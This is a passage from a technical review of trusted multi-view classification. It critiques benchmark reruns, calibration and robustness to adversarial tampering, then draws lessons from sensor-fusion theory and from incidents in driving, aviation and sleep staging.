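The choice of test items probably changes the results by only a point or two. Yilin Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.95 points for TMC on Scene15, while Lu and colleagues report 0.19. With a test set of 897 items, drawing new items for each run should produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so Zhang's team seems to have drawn new items and Lu's team seems to have kept the same set. An unusually easy or hard test set would slightly raise or lower every method's results together.

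Tuning is a more plausible explanation. Lu and colleagues chose a learning rate for each dataset, following ETMC's approach, and used it for all the evidential methods, including ECML. Sharing a learning rate favours the methods it suits. Their own data-loading code may also have scaled the features differently.

ETF's view classifiers may have been trained at too low a learning rate in the rerun. On Scene15, Lu and colleagues trained them at a rate of 0.01 and the trust networks at 0.003. Yilin Zhang and colleagues describe a single starting rate of 0.001. If they used it for ETF too, the view classifiers learned at a tenth of the intended rate. On CUB, the rerun's rate would match the original, and the two papers' results differ by less than two points. ETF also did badly on two other datasets in the rerun, scoring 19.5% on LandUse and 42.9% on Leaves, where ETMC scored 65.5% and 98.9%.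 On both, ETF's accuracy varied by more than seven points between runs, which suggests that training failed and that these scores are weak evidence about trust discounting itself.

With ETF's training, the best single view of Scene15 reached 75.15%. Using all three views, ECML in one rerun and ETF in the other both scored well below that.

The Scene15 results most plausibly mean that each method can reach roughly its published accuracy when properly tuned. But the support for ECML is not fully independent, because Cai Xu, Ziyu Guan and Wei Zhao co-authored both the ECML paper and the 2026 rerun.

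The HMDB results are harder to explain. Both papers list 6,718 clips and two views of 1,000 numbers each. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, ECML and TMDL-OA reached about 90%, while TMC reached 65%. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, all eight methods scored between 72.6% and 75.6%. The gap of 18 points might come from tuning or from a different feature file with the same dimensions. The 2026 paper doesn't include HMDB, so there is no third result. Running both teams' code on one copy of the features would probably show which explanation is right.

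TMUR's accuracy figures come from the paper that introduced it. TMUR has the highest or joint highest accuracy on all seven datasets in the main comparison and on three of the seven in the appendix, although the main text gives the appendix count as six. Some leads are tiny, such as 0.15 points on PIE, equivalent to a fifth of one test photograph. Yilin Zhang and colleagues chose two of TMUR's training weights separately for each dataset, but the benchmark is split only into training and test items, with no validation set for choosing the weights. If they used the test items, TMUR had an advantage, though probably a slight one, since its accuracy changed smoothly over a broad range of weights.

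The results are clearer on two larger datasets. On YouTubeFace, TMUR scored 87.8% and ETMC 86.9%, and on MVoxCeleb, TMUR scored 84.9% and ETMC 73.6%. ECML came last of the four methods on both datasets, behind TMC.

### Accurate answers with a large calibration error

In the 2026 rerun, ECML classified 98.0% of the Handwritten digits correctly and had a calibration error of 64.9%. As with TMC on 100Leaves, nearly all of that error was underconfidence, so ECML's average confidence must have been about 33%.

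Yilin Zhang and colleagues define confidence in this comparison as one minus the uncertainty mass, so a confidence of 33% means an uncertainty mass of 0.67. With ten classes, S is 10 ÷ 0.67, or about 15, which leaves only 5 units of evidence. If all 5 support the correct digit, its Dirichlet parameter is 6 and every other digit's is 1. The model then predicts the correct digit by a wide margin, even though that digit's probability is only 0.40 and the stated confidence is 33%.

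Having more classes makes this worse. With K classes, 95% confidence requires 19 × K units of evidence, which is 190 for ten classes and 1,900 for a hundred. Accordingly, TMC, ECML and TMUR all have their largest calibration errors on PIE, which has 68 classes, and Leaves, which has 100.

TMUR's calibration error averaged 18.23% over eight datasets, compared with 26.50% for the next best method, SAEML. About two thirds of that difference comes from two datasets, Animal and Leaves. TMUR is still badly underconfident on datasets with many classes. On Leaves it was right 99.7% of the time with an average confidence of about 55%, so someone who checked every answer with confidence below 60% would probably spend most of their time confirming correct ones.

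The ranking may depend on how confidence is defined. TMUR averages 22.3% on the more common version of calibration error, which uses the probability of the top class, but the paper reports this version only for TMUR. It also leaves ETF out of the calibration comparison, and Lu and colleagues report AUROC instead of calibration error, so neither paper shows whether trust discounting improves calibration.

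This kind of underconfidence is fairly easy to correct. Multiplying all of ECML's fused evidence on Handwritten by ten would raise a typical confidence from 33% to 83%. The predicted classes and the ranking of items by uncertainty would stay the same, so AUROC wouldn't change. An engineer could fit the multiplier on held-out data. Much of the calibration table may therefore reflect how much evidence each method happens to produce.

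A single multiplier cannot correct a classifier that is underconfident on ordinary items and overconfident on conflicting ones, because raising confidence on every item would help the first group and make the second worse. None of the three papers computes calibration error separately for items whose views disagree, which would be necessary to detect this pattern.

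## What happens when someone tampers with a view?

Random noise from a broken sensor often leaves a network with little evidence for any class. An attacker can instead add an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input calculated to make the network wrong. The attacker can also calculate the change to produce strong evidence for the wrong class. Fusion rules that give confident views more influence then favour the tampered view.

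Suppose two intact views of a two-class item each hold 38 units of evidence for the correct class, and an attacker controls a third view. Under averaging, the third view reverses the answer once it holds more than 76 units for the wrong class. At 80 units, the fused uncertainty mass is 0.037, below the 0.05 of each intact view, so the attack also makes the answer look better supported. Dempster's rule strengthens the result when the two intact views agree, so the attacker needs more than 798 units. This protects less than it seems to, because with an exponential evidence function, a raw score of 3.6 gives 38 units, 4.3 gives 76 and 6.7 gives 798.

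Discounted belief fusion handles this case better. With λ = 1, discounting removes nearly all of the tampered view's belief because that view disagrees with both others, and the answer stays correct no matter how much evidence the attacker adds. But the uncertainty mass rises to about 0.93, which may be enough for an attacker who aims to make the system unusable.

### Accuracy with one view under attack

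In *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) attacked only one randomly chosen view of each test item, changing each feature by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. In the table, QMF and PDF weight views by their estimated confidence, and RDML is the paper's own defence. Each cell gives accuracy on clean items, then under attack.

| Method | PIE | Scene15 | 100Leaves | Fashion |
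|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMC | 91.9%, 17.8% | 67.7%, 18.2% | 86.8%, 21.0% | 95.4%, 31.3% |
| ETMC | 93.8%, 40.3% | 71.6%, 13.5% | 98.4%, 73.4% | 96.2%, 74.9% |
| ECML | 93.7%, 41.6% | 73.2%, 6.7% | 94.6%, 54.4% | 95.2%, 18.3% |
| QMF | 88.8%, 18.8% | 65.2%, 7.5% | 95.2%, 22.8% | 98.8%, 15.6% |
| PDF | 90.9%, 11.3% | 69.6%, 11.3% | 98.0%, 5.9% | 98.9%, 15.3% |
| RDML | 97.8%, 89.0% | 74.4%, 48.7% | 97.9%, 87.3% | 99.0%, 91.2% |

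All four datasets have three views, so two views of every item were intact. Even so, ECML's accuracy on Scene15 fell to the level of random guessing among 15 classes. In its own paper, ECML scored 57.0% on Scene15 items with noisy or swapped views. The set-ups differ, but the 50-point gap suggests that accuracy under random corruption is a poor predictor of accuracy under deliberate tampering.

More views don't reliably help. TMC fell from 92.4% to 72.4% on MSRCV1 and from 35.7% to 15.4% on NUS-WIDE, although both datasets have five views.

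ECML's uncertainty on PIE was also significantly lower under attack than on clean data, even though more than half the answers were now wrong. The arithmetic for averaging predicts this drop when an attack adds evidence to one view. Anyone who checked only the most uncertain answers would have had less reason to look at the attacked items than at the clean ones.

The attack on a single view is somewhat artificial for these datasets. In PIE and Scene15, all the views come from one photograph, so altering the photograph would change every view. The experiment fits separate sensors better, where an attacker may be able to reach only one. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), which studies a two-view classifier for financial images, distinguishes tampering with exactly one view from coordinated tampering with both. When Wang and colleagues attacked more views of MSRCV1, every method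 lost accuracy.

### Can an attacker mislead the trust network too?

TF's trust network takes the view's features and its classifier's opinion as inputs, and tampering with the view changes both. If the network still assigns low trust, discounting limits how much evidence the view can contribute. With two classes, the limit is two thirds of a unit at a trust of 0.25 and 198 units at 0.99, so an attacker generally has to raise both the trust and the evidence to succeed. One change to the features can do both, because the classifier and the trust network use the same features.

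It is unclear how much harder this is than misleading the classifier alone, because Lu and colleagues tested TF with random noise and Wang and colleagues left TF out of their comparison. The closest evidence comes from QMF and PDF. On clean data, both were more accurate than TMC on average over the six datasets. Under attack, average accuracy was 24% for QMF, 19% for PDF and 29% for TMC. Neither QMF nor PDF uses TF's trust network, but their learned confidence estimates gave them no protection.

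Confidence can fail in this way without an attacker. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), a system that fused text and tabular data from Reddit had an error rate of 22.7%, which rose to 45.0% when the text failed. Gating the channels by confidence gave the same error rates, because the failed channel stayed confident. Gating by a measure of competence lowered the error rate with failed text to 30.9%, close to the 29.4% of an oracle that always used the best single channel. But on a second dataset, competence gating didn't help when the text failed (48.2% against 48.0%), and on clean Reddit data it made the error rate slightly worse.

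TF's design does have one advantage under attack. Each trust network takes only its own view as input, so tampering with a camera can't lower the trust in the lidar. TMUR's router takes all the views as input, so tampering with one could shift weight away from the intact ones. ETF is only partly protected, because the tampered features also enter its pseudo-view. That may not matter much, since ETMC has the same pseudo-view and still beat TMC under attack on five of the six datasets. Perhaps this was because most of the pseudo-view's features were intact.

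### Separating tampered features from clean ones

RDML tries to repair a tampered view before fusion. It first trains an evidence network for each view on a mixture of clean and attacked items, with a penalty for disagreement between views, and then freezes these networks. The rest of the method works as follows:

1. The frozen network computes evidence for each class from the view. A second network turns that evidence into a score between 0 and 1 for every feature, where a high score means that the feature is probably clean.
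2. Multiplying the features by their scores gives a "clean" part, and multiplying them by one minus their scores gives an "adversarial" part. Training pushes the clean part to predict the correct class and the adversarial part to predict a wrong one.
3. Another network corrects the adversarial part and adds it back to the clean part, since even damaged features may hold useful information.
4. An attention step reduces the influence of features that still look unreliable. The view's evidence then goes into Dempster's rule.

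RDML had the highest accuracy under attack on all six datasets. Some of that advantage comes from adversarial training, which adds attacked items to the training data. The methods in the table above didn't use it, so Wang and colleagues also tested ETMC, ECML, PDF and TMNR (another evidential method) with it. ECML's accuracy under attack rose from 18.3% to 90.7% on Fashion, but fell from 41.6% to 7.5% on PIE. ETMC fell to 1.47% on PIE, exactly the rate for guessing among 68 people. Training probably failed there, so these versions are a weaker comparison than they could have been.

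The reported average lead of 6.36 points over the runner-up is also slightly too high. On MSRCV1, the paper compares RDML's 89.1% with 81.4%, but ETMC without adversarial training scored 83.8%. Using ETMC's score as the runner-up there lowers the average lead to about 6.0 points.

A more serious doubt comes from the test of stronger attacks. On PIE, RDML scored 89.0% when features could change by 0.03 and 94.3% when they could change by 0.1. Wang and colleagues take this as further evidence of robustness. But the larger limit includes every change that the smaller one allows, so an attacker who searches well can't do worse with it. The search probably missed the most harmful changes, and a better one might lower RDML's accuracy considerably. (The score for each feature includes random sampling, which can make such a search harder.)

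In the tests of individual components, removing the attention step lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points on three datasets. Removing feature separation lowered accuracy on PIE to 5.4%, below plain TMC's 17.8%. The remaining parts evidently don't work without it, so the size of that drop is weak evidence of how much feature separation adds to an ordinary classifier.

RDML's uncertainty rose when many views of MSRCV1 were attacked. When only a few were attacked, it stayed close to its level on clean data, although attacking one view was enough to lower accuracy from 99.5% to 89.1%. Average uncertainty therefore gave little sign of the extra errors. Measuring AUROC on the attacked items would show whether wrong answers at least tended to have higher uncertainty than correct ones.

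### Filtering views with a statistical test

In *Enhancing Testing Time Robustness for Trusted Multi View Classification in the Wild*, Liu and colleagues present a filter that works on a trained classifier without retraining. They designed it for noisy views that retain some evidence. In the CUB dataset, a view made entirely of noise typically had an uncertainty mass between 0.7 and 1.0, which left up to about 4 units of evidence that could mislead the fusion rule.

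The filter needs n validation items and a rate α, normally 0.05:

1. Record each view's uncertainty mass on the validation items and sort the values in ascending order.
2. Set that view's threshold to the value at position (1 − α)·(n + 1), rounded up. With 200 items and α = 0.05, this is the 191st value.
3. If the view's uncertainty on a new item is above the threshold, multiply its evidence by α. Otherwise leave it alone.
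4. Fuse the views with any of the usual rules.

This is the threshold from conformal prediction. If intact views of new items are exchangeable with those in the validation set, as conformal prediction requires, the filter wrongly weakens at most 5% of the new intact views on average. There is no guarantee about how many bad views it catches.

Liu and colleagues describe the filter as multiple testing because it tests every view of every item separately. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, 10,000 intact views produce about 500 false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which they cite, uses the whole set of test results to set a threshold that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged cases. The filter's threshold is fixed in advance, so the filter doesn't limit that share. If 1% of 10,000 views are bad and the filter catches all 100, it also flags about 495 intact ones, so about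 83% of its alarms are false.

The paper's formal guarantee doesn't fill this gap. Under its definition, a kept view counts as a false discovery if its uncertainty is above the threshold, but the filter keeps only views at or below the threshold, so the count is always zero. The printed formula for the p-value also has its inequality reversed, and would give the most uncertain view a p-value of 1. The threshold in step 2 is applied in the right direction, so this error may not have affected the experiments.

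With random noise in half of the views, the filter raised mean accuracy by 10.9 points for averaging, 5.6 for Dempster's rule and 4.9 for adding evidence. The largest gains were on CUB, where accuracy with Dempster's rule rose from 65.3% to 83.8%. On clean data, accuracy changed by less than a point. But some gains depend heavily on α. Liu and colleagues tried fifteen values for Dempster's rule on Caltech101, and the gain was 2.3 points at the default of 0.05 and at most 0.3 at any other value.

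The filter flags only unusually high uncertainty, and the tests used only random noise. The filter helps the attacker when a confidently wrong view keeps all its evidence while an intact but uncertain one loses evidence, possibly 95% of it. One could also flag unusually low uncertainty, but an attacker who knows this can aim for an ordinary level.

Any check against validation data also assumes that nobody has tampered with the training process. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* includes an experiment in which an attacker poisoned the data for a task on Telegram. As the poisoning got stronger, the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%. Accuracy on validation data rose too, from 73% to 89%, and conformal coverage stayed near 90%.

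### Attacks on cameras, lidar and radar

In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that altering only the camera images could make their camera–lidar model miss objects or detect ones that weren't there. This challenged the belief that extra sensors automatically reduce the risk of attack. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) reports that tampering with the camera alone compromised all six camera–lidar models tested. Mean average precision, a score for object detection with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.824 to as low as 0.353. Attacks on the lidar alone can also succeed. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) made a car undetectable to a fusion model by changing only the lidar data.

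In the latest work, *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) extend these tests to radar. They tampered with one sensor at a time in five models, two for detecting objects and three for estimating depth. Even moderate changes to the camera images caused severe losses, while changes to the radar data did much less damage. Zhou and colleagues explain that the models depend strongly on dense camera features and usually filter or down-weight the sparse radar data. If so, the small effect of radar tampering also reflects a weakness, because a model that makes little use of radar can't fall back on it when the camera fails. The camera attacks were blurs and lens distortions that needed no knowledge of the model, so a better-informed attacker might do more harm through either sensor.

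Much less is known about tampering with several sensors at once. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025 and found that most examined single sensors and only a few examined the fusion step. In their own simulation, coordinated tampering with two sensors produced phantom objects with high confidence. They didn't test the attack on a vehicle. The result matters especially for conflict-aware fusion, because sensors that report the same phantom object don't conflict, so a conflict score would stay low.

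Adversarial training on one input channel can also reduce robustness to attacks on others, according to research described in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026). The proposed remedy was adversarial training on all channels together. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a model's channels differ greatly in how vulnerable they are, and adapts the training to those differences. The survey also covers MMCert, which it calls the first certified defence for models with several kinds of input. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can push performance below a certain level, but the proof doesn't cover larger attacks.

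### Two credible views in conflict

Suppose view A supports "safe", view B supports "unsafe", and someone has tampered with exactly one of them. If nothing in the data makes either view less credible, no rule can be right more than half the time. The classifier then faces the same problem as with a swapped view in a two-view dataset.

More generally, let q be the probability, given everything the classifier receives, that A is the intact view. No rule can be right more often than the larger of q and 1 − q. A trust network can help by learning from past data that q isn't one half, for example because the camera fails more often than the lidar. But an attacker can choose which view to tamper with, and may well choose the one the system trusts more. The learned q then no longer applies. To do better, the system needs information from outside the two views, such as a third sensor or a physical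 inspection, or it has to decline to answer.

With three views, a rule that has only their reports to go on can't both resist every attack on a single view and follow a lone dissenting view when it is right. To resist every such attack, the rule must return the correct class whenever two views are intact and report it, whatever the third reports. Given two reports of "safe" and one of "unsafe", it must therefore return "safe", since the "unsafe" report might come from a tampered view. It will do so even when the "unsafe" report is correct.

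### How many sensors are enough?

Engineers worked on this problem for ordinary sensors long before multi-view networks. In *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990), each sensor returns an interval instead of a single number, for example 18 to 20 degrees. A sensor is correct if its interval contains the true value and isn't too wide. If at most f of the n sensors are incorrect, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The fused interval runs from the smallest value that lies in at least n − f intervals to the largest.

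If three thermometers return 18–20, 19–21 and 30–32 degrees and at most one is wrong, the fused interval is 19–20. The third must be faulty because its range doesn't overlap with that interval. If they return 10–12, 11–15 and 14–16 degrees, the fused interval is 11–15. The first and third can't both be right, but Marzullo notes that in such a case nothing shows which is wrong. With only two thermometers, at 18–20 and 30–32 degrees, the fused interval is 18–32, which contains the true value but is hardly useful.

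In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used proof-checking software to confirm that the fused interval always contains the correct value. He generally prefers a later rule by Schmid and Schossmaier because, with that rule, small changes in the readings cause only small changes in the result.

The number of sensors needed to keep the fused interval usefully narrow depends on how they can fail:

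| Type of failure | Sensors needed for f faulty ones | For one faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The system can detect every failure | f + 1 | 2 |
| Wrong interval, but of limited width | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Wrong interval of any width | 3f + 1 | 4 |

The last figure also appears in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, where Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. With unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two thirds of the generals are loyal, because a traitor can tell different generals different things. The bound matters when several computers have to agree on the sensor readings, but not when a single computer receives every reading directly.

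Later methods have similar limits. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) requires that attackers control fewer than half of the sensors. In simulations with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that Marzullo's rule performed well as long as at most a third of them were faulty.

These guarantees assume that every sensor without a fault is correct. They don't carry over easily to classifiers, because image classifiers often err even on good data. Suppose three views are each right 75% of the time, about as often as Scene15's best view, and err independently. If an attacker controls one of them, the correct class gets a majority only when both of the others are right, which happens 56% of the time.

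Marzullo also assumes that sensors fail independently. If each sensor fails 1% of the time, a majority fails in 0.03% of cases with three sensors and 0.001% with five. If a common cause, such as fog or a software error, also disables all of them 0.1% of the time, these figures become 0.13% and 0.10%, so the two extra sensors reduce failures by only about a quarter. Networks that learn from the same data may similarly share weaknesses, and an attacker who finds one may be able to use it on several views.

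An attacker can also break the bound by moving from one sensor to another. Marzullo considers sensors that fail and then recover, and shows that f must include every sensor that fails while the system is collecting its readings. An attacker who tampers with one sensor at a time but reaches three during collection therefore counts as three faulty sensors. Under the strictest assumption in the table, the system would then need ten sensors.

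## What does this change where errors cause harm?

A system that can't determine which view to trust still has to act, but instead of picking a class, it can collect more data, hand the case to a person, or switch to a state where an error does little harm, such as stopping a car at the roadside. A fused opinion is useful for safety only if it helps the system choose between these actions.

### From an opinion to an action

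The best action depends on how much harm errors cause and how likely they are. Suppose hitting the ice at full speed is 100 times as bad as slowing the *Titanic* down. The ship should then slow down whenever the probability of "unsafe" is above 1%. Before trust was included, every fusion rule wrongly returned "safe" for the three observers, but each gave "unsafe" a probability of at least 32%, so the ship should slow down under every rule. Even with the dolphin and four identical polar bears, the probability of "unsafe" was 8%, which is still above the threshold.

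This makes the choice of fusion rule look less important than it is. The ship also has to sail at full speed on clear routes, which requires a probability of "unsafe" below 1% there. On Handwritten, ECML gave a typical correct digit a probability of about 0.40. A classifier that underconfident would never put "unsafe" below 1%, so the ship would always sail slowly. When errors cause serious harm, small probabilities have to be accurate, and the benchmarks hardly test this.

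Collecting more data is worthwhile if the new reading could change the action and arrives in time. A second photograph from the same angle usually can't change the action. If a lidar scan could settle the question but would take longer than a car needs to reach the object, the car should brake first.

In selective prediction, a classifier decides only the cases whose uncertainty is below a threshold and passes the rest to a person or a fallback. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage, and should also reduce selective risk if the uncertain cases tend to be the wrong ones.

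For example, a classifier might label 1,000 cases, of which a person has time to check 100. The views agree on 900 cases, and the classifier gets 18 of these wrong. They conflict on the other 100, and it gets 40 of those wrong.

| Cases handed to the person | Cases decided | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 58 | 5.8% |
| The 100 with conflicting views | 900 | 18 | 2.0% |
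| 100 chosen at random | 900 | about 52 | 5.8% |
| 100 chosen at random from those where the views agree | 900 | 56 | 6.2% |

Once the conflicting cases are removed, handing over a random half of the rest would leave the error rate at 2%. The rate would fall further only if, among the cases where the views agree, the uncertainty score tended to be higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones.

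The last row shows the result when conflicting cases get the lowest uncertainty. The person does just as much work, but the classifier has a higher error rate on the cases it decides alone than if it had decided everything. Dempster's rule can produce this ordering. Three observers who each hold 5 units of evidence for the same class get a fused uncertainty mass of 0.023, about ten times that of the captain, the dolphin and the polar bear. With a threshold of 0.01, the system would send the case where the observers agree to a person and decide the conflicting case itself. Bezirganyan and colleagues found the same tendency on the PIE photographs.

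A threshold on the class probability would do better in this example, because the agreeing observers reach 0.99 and the conflicting ones only 0.68. It would do worse with repeated views. In the example with the four polar bears and the dolphin, the wrong class gets a probability of 0.92, which many systems would accept.

Handing a case over also helps only if the person does better than the classifier. If the person gets 5 of the 100 conflicting cases wrong, the total falls from the classifier's 58 errors to 23. If the person has two seconds to look and gets 60 wrong, the total rises to 78.

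### Driving: does another sensor help or create conflicts?

Tesla took the position that a second type of sensor creates more trouble than it prevents. It stopped fitting radar to Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America in May 2021, according to a company statement that Electrek quoted. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had argued a month earlier that cameras are more precise than radar, so it made more sense to improve the cameras than to fuse the two. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* relays a Washington Post report that some of Tesla's engineers had warned him against the change.

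Musk extended the argument to competitors in August 2025. Electrek (2025) quotes him as writing that "lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention." In the same post, which Futurism also quotes, he asked "which one wins?" if these sensors disagree with the cameras.

Benchmarks give some evidence that extra views can make a classifier worse if it fuses them badly. In Lu and colleagues' rerun on Scene15, ECML did worse with all three views than the best single view did under ETF's training.

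But this is a reason to improve the fusion rule rather than remove the extra sensor. A system with radar can learn to ignore it wherever the cameras are better. Removing the radar would end the disagreement, but the uncertainty about the road would remain. The system would have no other sensor to use when the sun blinds the cameras, and it would lose a sign that they might be wrong.

Tesla relies on redundancy among its cameras. In its recall notice *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*, the company argues that lane changes remain safe when a side camera is blocked because the cameras' fields of view overlap. This works for dirt on one lens, but fog or low sun can degrade several cameras together, just as a common cause can defeat a majority of sensors.

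The main official evidence is *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA, when Tesla moved to cameras alone, it introduced a "degradation detection" system meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver, who must supervise Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) at all times. NHTSA identified nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact.

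Tesla concluded that a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes. Its answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Without radar, the software no longer had to resolve conflicts between radar and cameras, but it did have to detect when the cameras had become unreliable. This requires measuring the uncertainty of a single view, and NHTSA's findings suggest that the software didn't always do this successfully.

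Nine crashes alone don't give a crash rate, though. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. It also requested all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of camera-only perception. The title alone doesn't establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

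NHTSA also asked how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, when it alerts the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres every second. If recognition takes two seconds and the driver needs three more to understand the situation, the car travels about 140 metres before anyone reacts. Even a correct uncertainty score may be useless if it arrives after that.

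The case against relying on cameras alone comes mostly from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis with cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo (2026) writes that more than 200 million miles of driving have shown that safe autonomy at scale needs more than cameras. Those miles are good evidence that a car with all three sensors can work, but weaker evidence that the extra sensors are the reason, because Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in many other ways.

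Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports a more direct comparison. Waymo found during training that visibility was far better with all three sensors than with one or more removed. This comparison holds the company and the software roughly constant, but it measures visibility, not crashes. It is also Waymo's own account, and Waymo sells the more expensive design.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts part of Tesla's argument. Electrek (2026) reports that he told an interviewer cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human drivers. But he objects that with weak sensing, safety gains level off too early for a driverless car. ASCII.jp's *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由 Waymoが明かした自動運転の壁と自社製プロセッサー* (2026), on a talk by Waymo's Daniel Rosenband, places the difficulty in the step from 99.9% to 99.99%. If we read these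 figures as the share of situations handled correctly, that step removes nine out of ten remaining failures. One would expect a second kind of sensor to matter most in these cases, which are also the hardest to find in a test set of 400 digits.

Besides their price, the extra sensors add wiring and weight, and having more parts raises the risk of failure, according to ASCII.jp. TechSpot's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* reports Tesla's claim that cars without radar kept or improved their safety ratings in the US and Europe and did better at braking automatically for pedestrians. This claim is consistent with Dolgov's position, since such ratings concern driver assistance.

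The two sides still disagreed in late 2026. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a cheaper sixth generation of its system that keeps all three sensors. Sterling Anderson, who once ran Tesla's Autopilot programme and is now product chief at General Motors, criticised the removal of radar in an interview on 27 October. Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk* reports his argument that radar measures relative speed directly and still works in some conditions where cameras fail. GM plans to combine cameras, radar and lidar in a system for 2028. The system would let drivers stop watching the road in some conditions and give them early notice before they have to take over.

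Tesla still relies on cameras alone, but Musk acknowledged in October 2026 that its robotaxis have trouble detecting small animals in the dark, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. According to *Elon Musk reconnaît que les robotaxis de Tesla ont un problème*, the service in Austin had just moved its closing time from 10 to 11 p.m., still an hour earlier than at its launch. Closing at night is a crude form of selective prediction in which the company declines a whole group of cases in advance because it doesn't trust the system to recognise the dangerous ones individually.

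NHTSA's investigation had meanwhile become an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

A timely warning helps only if the driver is paying attention. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators hadn't confirmed that FSD was active, so the crash isn't evidence about its sensors. The article also describes automation complacency, people's tendency to pay less attention as a system handles more of the routine work. This limits selective prediction in cars, because as the system improves,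 its driver gets less practice at the cases it hands over.

### Aircraft: comparing sensors and handing over control

Aviation has decades of experience with redundant sensors, and two well-documented cases show different ways for the redundancy to fail.

The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down when this angle seemed too high, but it used only one of the two sensors on any flight. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed the reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019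 after another false reading, killing 157 people.

In the terms used here, MCAS had two views and never computed the conflict between them. A separate alert should have warned the pilots that the sensors disagreed, but Boeing hadn't enabled it correctly and it didn't appear on the Lion Air flight. The day before, another crew met the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and landed safely. So handover could work, but it depended on the crew finding the right response to a fault they hadn't been told about.

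The US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesign in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Two readings alone can't show which sensor is faulty, but the system doesn't have to identify it because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. Taking no action is a good response to conflicting inputs when people can do without the function for a while.

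On Air France flight 447, the flight computers detected that the airspeed readings conflicted, but the handover to the pilots failed. The Airbus A330 had three probes for measuring airspeed. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked them over the Atlantic and their readings became inconsistent. The computers disconnected the autopilot and switched to a control mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall. One of the pilots then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

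France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that the crew never understood that they had stalled. The speed readings had been wrong for no more than about a minute. One factor the BEA listed was the lack of a clear display of the speed inconsistency the computers had already found. The pilots could see that the autopilot was off, but the cockpit didn't plainly show them why.

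The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could raise the speed enough to restart the warning. A missing warning could therefore mean either that there was no stall or that the system had rejected the data it needed to detect one. A classifier's single uncertainty score is similarly ambiguous if it can be low both when the views agree and when a confident majority has outweighed the correct view.

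More probes of the same type wouldn't have helped flight 447 much, since the ice affected all of them. Trust discounting wouldn't have helped much either, unless it had learned to lower trust in all three probes at once, and even then the system would have had to hand over control. The accident depended on what happened after the handover, which fusion research rarely studies.

### Medicine: a person who has time to check

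Sleep staging is a more promising setting for handover. An expert normally labels a recording after the night is over, so nobody has to take over within seconds. Tian and colleagues tested their conflict-aware classifier on four public collections of sleep recordings, always on people whose recordings they had kept out of training. The table compares its accuracy with that of a version that averages the views and that of the best competing network the paper classes as single-view.

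| Dataset | People | Conflict-aware fusion | Averaging | Best single-view network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepEDF-20 | 20 | 87.2% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
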